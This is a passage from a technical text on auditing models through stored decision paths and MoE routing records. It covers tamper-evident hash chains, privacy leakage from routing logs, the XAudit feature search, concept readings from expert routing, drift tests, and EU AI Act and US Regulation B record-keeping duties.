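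Yang and colleagues allow one exception. When the program has repaired the join between two turns, a token there may have no record, so they use the previous token's record instead. They do this only where training ignores the result, for at most 0.003% of positions. This is harmless in training, but an auditor could ask about one of these tokens, so an archive should mark any filled-in entries.

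### Protecting records against later changes

An operator accused of a bad decision might edit the log. Rerunning the input would expose an invented path, because the new run would differ from it almost everywhere, but it wouldn't expose a small edit. If reruns already differ from an unedited log in about six of 384 experts, nobody would notice that someone had changed two.

A hash chain makes small edits visible. A hash function turns any file into a short code, often of 32 bytes, and changing a single character of the file changes the code completely. Each entry in the chain combines the new record $r_i$ with the previous code:

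$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, r_i).$$

If someone alters record 500, the code $h_{500}$ no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. The operator could recalculate all the later codes to hide the change. To prevent this, the operator should send the latest code to an outside party at regular intervals, for example once a day. Any edit to an earlier record would then conflict with a code the operator can't change.

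The chain takes up almost no space. The routing record for a 1,000-token response is 384,000 bytes, and the code adds 32 bytes. However, the chain only proves that nobody has changed the record since the program wrote it. If the program shifted the record by one position when writing it, the record would still pass every test of the chain.

A chain also makes deletion awkward, because removing a customer's record would break the chain. The operator can chain the codes of the records instead of the records, then delete a record and keep its code. Each record should include a long random number that the operator deletes along with it. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short record, such as a leaf number, and confirm the guess by calculating its code and comparing it with the one kept.

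### What a record reveals about the input

A path can contain private information even if the log doesn't include the input. Anyone with a copy of the loan tree can work out facts about the applicant's debts, job and savings from her leaf number.

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* reports that expert numbers are less anonymous than they look. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 35,960 possible selections, which can carry about 15 bits, so its 24 layers can carry about 360 bits per token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 200,000 takes fewer than 18 bits. The real amount is lower than 360 because the layers are related, but it is still well above 18.

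Someone who has both the log and the model's weights could also recover the text by trial and error. In most language models, the routing of a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker can run every possible first token through the model, keep the one whose experts match the log, and then do the same for the second token. Small differences between runs offer little protection, since the right token would still match in almost every layer.

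Deleting the conversations but keeping the routing records therefore doesn't make the log anonymous. The operator should apply the same access rules, encryption and deletion dates to the records as to the text. If the law requires the operator to keep logs for a fixed time, that period has to cover both the records and the text.

An operator who wants to hold less sensitive data can keep full records of all decisions for a few weeks, then delete all but those for disputed or sampled decisions. Storing fewer layers of each path would also reveal less, but an auditor could then not see the complete path.

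## Auditing a model with stored paths

Auditors usually ask about the whole model rather than one decision. A regulator may ask whether a bank's decision tree uses postcodes. A developer may ask what a language model was doing when it answered wrongly, or whether this year's decisions follow different paths from last year's. The auditor can answer some of these questions from stored paths alone, but must also query the model for the rest.

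### Searching for a forbidden feature

An auditor who may read the tree can simply look through its tests. Banks often keep their models confidential, however, so Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, study an auditor who can only send inputs and receive the output and the path for each. The auditor wants to know whether the tree is sensitive to one feature, meaning that for at least one input, changing that feature alone changes the output. The search has six steps:

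1. Send any input. The bank returns the output and the tests on the path.
2. If one of the tests uses the feature, answer "yes" and stop.
3. If the number of queries has reached a limit set in advance, answer "no" and stop.
4. Pick a random test on the path and change the input so that it would take the other branch there.
5. Compare the new input with every path received so far. If it meets all the conditions of one of them, the tree would only return that path again, so draw random inputs until one fits no known path.
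6. Send that input and go back to step 2.

The auditor does the comparison in step 5 without contacting the bank, so it uses no queries. Every query then reaches a new leaf, so the search never uses more queries than the tree has leaves.

Suppose the bank adds a postcode test to the loan tree, giving it five tests and six leaves. Applicants with high debts, a new job and enough savings used to get the loan, but the tree now refuses those from certain postcodes. Suppose also that changing only the postcode on a random application changes the outcome in 1% of cases.

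Without stored paths, the auditor has to send pairs of applications that differ only in postcode until a pair gets two different outcomes. The chance that none of $n$ pairs does so is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. Each pair takes two queries, so the auditor needs 598 queries for a 95% chance of finding the postcode rule.

With paths, the search could go like this:

| Query | Debts | Months in job | Savings, in instalments | Tests on the path |
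|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 | 1 | Debts, missed payment |
| 2 | 45% | 30 | 1 | Debts, job |
| 3 | 45% | 7 | 1 | Debts, job, savings |
| 4 | 45% | 7 | 3 | Debts, job, savings, postcode |

The fourth path contains the postcode test, regardless of the postcode in the application. A less lucky auditor who visited the leaf for missed payments first would need five queries.

Yadav and colleagues ran the search 1,000 times on each of several trees trained on public data. The table gives the average number of queries.

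| Data and feature | Depth | Nodes | Nodes that test the feature | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, gender | 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex | 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

Paths clearly help, but the comparison overstates by how much. Random testing stops when an output changes, while the path search stops as soon as the feature appears in a node's test, which is easier. All these trees contained the feature, so the averages measure only the effort needed to reach a "yes". To be certain of a "no", the auditor has to see every leaf, about 515 of them in a tree with 1,030 nodes. In the journal version, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2024) still conclude that decision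 paths help a lot on average but may not in the worst case.

### Does the guarantee hold?

The 2022 version of *XAudit* includes a theorem about this search. Let $s$ be the share of pairs with different outputs among all pairs that differ only in the feature. A successful auditor must always answer "no" if $s = 0$, and must answer "yes" with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $s$ is above a threshold $\epsilon$. The theorem states that the search meets both requirements with $\delta = 0$ for any $\epsilon$, using a number of queries proportional to the number of nodes.

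As stated, the theorem is false for "yes" answers, because a tree can test a feature that never changes the output. Suppose a learning algorithm splits a group of applicants by postcode because 90% of one part and 60% of the other would default, so both leaves output "refuse". If the tree uses postcode nowhere else, $s$ is 0 and the correct answer is "no", but the search finds the postcode test on a path and returns "yes".

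An auditor can fix this by continuing after postcode first appears in a path. The auditor sends the same application again with a postcode from the other side of the test. If the outcome changes, the tree is sensitive to postcode. If it doesn't, the auditor explores the remaining leaves, then looks for two with different outputs whose conditions conflict only on postcode. The tree is sensitive to postcode if such a pair exists, and not sensitive otherwise. Comparing the leaves needs no more queries.

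A "no" is certain only if the limit in step 3 is high enough for the search to cover every leaf. The auditor doesn't know the number of leaves in advance, but can tell when all of them have been found, because the collected paths then include both branches of every test. The printed algorithm lacks this check. If its limit is higher than the number of leaves, step 5 never ends, because it keeps searching for an input that fits no known path and no such input exists.

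Even a correct "no" applies only to the feature the auditor asked about. Yadav and colleagues mention that a home postcode can stand in for race. If a tree's decisions to reject people are based on postcode, an auditor who asks about race would still correctly be told "no".

The search has to run the model on selected inputs. An auditor who has only the log can instead count the stored paths that contain the forbidden test. This count also shows how many real applicants the test affected, which the search doesn't. If none of 10,000 randomly sampled paths contains the test, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of similar applications reach it, though it could still be in the tree.

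### When the reported paths may be false

All of this assumes the bank reports its outputs and paths truthfully. If it answers every query from a second tree that has no postcode test, no query can reveal the deception. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

A bank might also report true outputs but delete the postcode test from its paths. The auditor might notice this, because all applications that meet a path's conditions should get the same outcome. With the test deleted, two applications could have the same reported path but different outcomes.

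The number of cases needed to audit a model with stored paths depends on how many cases share a path. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study explanations that consist of a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the model within it. A decision path fits this description because the inputs that reach the leaf form a region and the rule is a constant output. The auditor in their study sees the outputs and explanations for a random sample of inputs but can't choose the inputs. Checking an explanation takes several inputs from the same region, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs more data when the regions are smaller.

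Regions shrink quickly as the number of features grows. If an explanation restricts each of 20 independent features to half of its cases, its region covers $1/2^{20}$ of all cases, or about one in a million. If 10,000 applicants pooled their refusal letters, most would find nobody else in their region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't audit such explanations and that an auditor needs more access to the model. A path with three conditions can cover several per cent of all cases, so short paths are much easier to check. An auditor who can choose the inputs, as in *XAudit*, can send the model many inputs that meet the same conditions.

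Cryptography offers another safeguard. Before it makes any decisions, the bank could publish a commitment, a code calculated from its tree. It could later prove that a reported path belongs to the tree behind that code without revealing the rest of the tree. *VeriML* (2019), which deals with machine learning sold as a service, notes that a commitment to a tree may reveal the tree's structure. To prevent this, it adds dummy nodes until all leaves have the same depth. The original loan tree, whose longest path has three tests, would then have eight leaves instead of five. A commitment prevents the bank from preparing a cleaner tree for the audit only if the bank also sends the same kind of proof with its decisions to real customers.

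### Reading concepts from a routing record

An auditor could find concepts in a routing record by looking up names for the experts, with the difficulties described earlier. In *Beyond the Trace*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead measure concepts in the hidden states, then learn to estimate those measurements from the routing alone.

They begin with the Jacobian lens, a method published by Gurnee and others in 2026. It compares a hidden state with one direction for each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. A high reading for "caution" means that the model could express that idea at this point, whether or not it ever writes the word. With about 200,000 directions, this gives far too many readings to follow, so Chen and colleagues reduce them to 64. For gpt-oss-20b, the procedure is:

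1. Collect 400 hidden states from one layer while the model solves mathematics problems.
2. Find the word directions that contribute most to these states, and keep 512.
3. Starting with the strongest, group directions whose cosine similarity is above 0.7, and keep the first 64 groups.
4. Average each group, giving more weight to stronger directions. The result is one axis.
5. Name each axis after the words closest to it.

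The readings for a hidden state $h$ are

$$\mathrm{J64}(h) = A^{+}(h - \mu),$$

where the columns of $A$ are the 64 axes, $\mu$ is the average hidden state on neutral text, and $A^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $A$, which allows for the overlap between axes.

Of the 64 axes, 26 have names that describe a kind of text, such as digits or a language other than English, rather than a concept. For another 16, the reading rises sharply when the axis's own words appear, which is good evidence for the name. This check can't confirm the names of 19 others, because the words they are taken from hardly ever appear in the answers. Chen and colleagues renamed the remaining three after the check contradicted their first names. They also report that in 99.6% of cases where an axis has a high reading, none of its words occurs within eight tokens. They take this as a sign that J64 reveals something the text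 doesn't, but we would expect the same result from an axis with the wrong name.

R64 is the estimate of these readings from routing. For each expert in three layers, the program adds up the expert's weights over the whole answer and divides by the number of tokens. If an expert has weights of 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0 on four tokens, its usage is 0.2. In gpt-oss-20b, this gives 96 numbers, and three more record how evenly the router spreads its weights in each layer. A ridge regression then finds the matrix $B$ that minimises

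$$\lVert Y - XB \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2,$$

where each row of $X$ holds the 99 routing numbers for one answer and the same row of $Y$ holds its average J64 readings. The second term penalises large coefficients, so that the regression doesn't fit accidents in the data.

These averages discard the order of the tokens and the combinations of experts across layers. R64 therefore describes which experts an answer used, not the path of any token. The record takes only 396 bytes (99 four-byte numbers), however long the answer is. But the calculation requires the router's weights, so a log that contains only expert numbers isn't enough.

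### How well routing predicts the readings

Chen and colleagues tested R64 on questions they had not used to fit it, in eight settings: two sizes of gpt-oss, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median correlation between R64 and J64 across the axes ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, so the estimates account for roughly half to three quarters of the variation on a typical axis. Depending on the setting, between 28 and 59 of the 64 axes had a correlation above 0.7, so an auditor who relies on "caution" should check the figure for that axis. With the routing of a single token, the correlation was only 0.42 to 0.48.

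As a control, the researchers shuffled the routing so that each answer's readings were paired with another answer's routing, and the correlations fell to about zero. This rules out an artefact of the regression, but the correlations would also have fallen if the routing carried information only about the question's topic.

A stricter test removes the variation that an answer's words and length already predict. Routing explained about 8% of what was left, and between 1% and 2% when the researchers swapped routing between answers to the same question. Routing therefore carries a little information about the individual answer that its words don't. An auditor who has the text could predict a large part of R64 without the routing record.

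Recording the router's weights added only 0.07 milliseconds to the 38.4 milliseconds that gpt-oss-20b took to generate a token. Calculating J64 during generation added 0.09 milliseconds, so R64 saves little time if the serving software gives access to hidden states. The software that Chen and colleagues used did not, so they had to run each finished answer through the model a second time to get J64, but not to get R64.

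### Choosing answers and editing the router

Chen and colleagues used the readings to pick the best of 64 answers to a question. They trained a classifier on one mathematics competition to predict from the readings whether an answer was correct, then applied it unchanged to three others. They also tested the method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, training on some of the questions and testing on others.

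| Method | gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, science |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer | 57.5% | 63.5% |
| Best answer by R64 | 60.1% | 67.8% |
| Best answer by J64 | 62.5% | 68.1% |
| Most common answer | 71.7% | n/a |
| Most common answer, votes weighted by R64 | 72.1% | n/a |

Routing carries some information about whether an answer is correct, though a simple majority vote is much more useful. The concept names don't contribute to this, since a classifier that used the routing numbers directly, without the 64 axes, did equally well, with an average difference of 0.1 percentage points. As with the random phrases in image classifiers, accuracy isn't evidence that the names are right.

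Better evidence comes from edits to the router. Chen and colleagues first examined three axes related to splitting a problem into cases, which had high readings in answers that never finished. They raised the router's scores for experts whose output pushed the hidden state in that direction. Accuracy fell from 38.1% to zero, and 98% of the answers reached the length limit. Promoting unrelated experts by the same amount reduced accuracy as much, but only the targeted edit produced long lists of cases, as the axes' names predict. One answer had 100 "Case" headings, while none of the 160 control answers had any.

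The second experiment is weaker. Five experts were more active in wrong answers, especially in the middle. Suppressing them shortened answers by 46 tokens on average, while an equally strong edit to random experts lengthened answers by 48. On 12 problems with 16 answers each, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 40.6%. That is five more correct answers out of 192, which could easily be chance. Only one of the five experts had the J64 profile, which the researchers describe as "hovering" over the problem's requirements instead of carrying out the calculation.

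These experts were not the ones that matter most in R64. The expert whose output pushed most consistently towards the hovering axis ranked 80th of 96 by coefficient size. A large coefficient means that an expert's usage helps to predict the reading, not that the expert causes it. The coefficient alone is therefore not enough evidence for an auditor to name an expert as the cause of a high "caution" reading.

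Nearly all of this work concerns competition mathematics, apart from the science questions used for selecting answers. Each model needs its own axes, and the researchers fitted a separate regression for each effort setting. Fitting a regression requires answers for which both the routing and the hidden states are available. An operator who plans to keep only a model's routing records therefore has to fit the regression before deleting the model.

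### Comparing groups and periods

An auditor can also compare how often different groups, or the same group at different times, take each path. For a tree, this means counting how many cases reach each leaf. Suppose the bank samples 1,000 applications from March and 1,000 from September, all decided by the original loan tree.

| Leaf | March | September | Expected in each month if nothing changed |
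|---|---|---|---|
| Low debts, no missed payment: approve | 520 | 500 | 510 |
| Low debts, missed payment: refuse | 110 | 115 | 112.5 |
| High debts, at least 12 months in job: approve | 240 | 215 | 227.5 |
| High debts, new job, low savings: refuse | 80 | 125 | 102.5 |
| High debts, new job, enough savings: approve | 50 | 45 | 47.5 |

A chi-squared test shows whether the difference could be chance. It compares each observed count $O$ with the expected count $E$:

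$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E}.$$

Summed over the ten counts, this comes to 12.0. Five leaves and two months give four degrees of freedom. If the paths had not changed, a value above 9.5 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a value of 12.0 or more about 1.7% of the time, so the paths probably changed.

The leaf counts also show where refusals increased, which the refusal rate alone would not. Refusals rose from 190 to 240, and 45 of the 50 additional refusals came from the leaf for low savings. Among applicants who reached the job test, the share with a new job rose from 35% to 44%. Among those who then reached the savings test, the share who failed it rose from 62% to 74%.

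The tree was the same in both months, so either the applicants or the data the bank collected about them changed. If the bank had also changed the tree, the auditor would have to run the September applications through the March version to separate the effect of the new tree from the effect of the new applications. If men and women reach the leaves at different rates, the stored paths show which tests produce the gap, and the auditor can then ask whether the bank needs those tests. The gap alone doesn't show that the tree uses sex, because men's and women's debts or savings may differ.

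In language models, most full paths occur only once, so an auditor can instead compare how often the router selects each expert, or the average R64 readings. Tokens in the same answer are related, so treating them as independent observations makes chance differences look significant. To avoid this, the auditor can use a permutation test, shuffling the labels "March" and "September" among whole answers many times and counting how often the shuffled data shows a difference at least as large as the real one.

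Testing each of gpt-oss-20b's 768 experts for a change at a 5% threshold would flag about 38 by chance, even if none had changed. Dividing the threshold by 768 is a simple, strict correction. The auditor should also check for changes in the serving software and for missing records, since either could look like a change in routing.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. A decision tree learned from data would normally count as an AI system under the Act, but one written entirely by hand may not, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

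| Rule | Duty | Does it require internal paths? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, to help identify risks and monitor its operation | No |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, the deployer must explain the system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of the decision | No |
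| US Regulation B | A lender must give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit | No |

Article 12 is most specific about remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list leaves out the model's internal steps, so an operator could record inputs and outputs and still have no path to show an auditor.

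The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the logging duties, so a bank should check whether the postponement covers it.

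Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must either give the reasons or explain the applicant's right to ask for them. Citing internal standards or a low score isn't enough. The official commentary says the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

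This comes close to a legal test of faithfulness. The clerk's letter in the first section would fail it, because the program never considered the applicant's missed payment. "Insecure income" would also be risky, since the tree tested only how long she had been in her job. The regulation's sample form includes "length of employment", which describes that test accurately. A lender can comply without storing the path, but a leaf number and a copy of the tree are a simple way to prove the reasons are true.

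Regulation B also requires lenders to keep, for 25 months, consumer applications, the information used to evaluate them and the statement of reasons. The AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. A European bank that deleted its logs after six months would have no path to check if an applicant disputed a refusal a year later.
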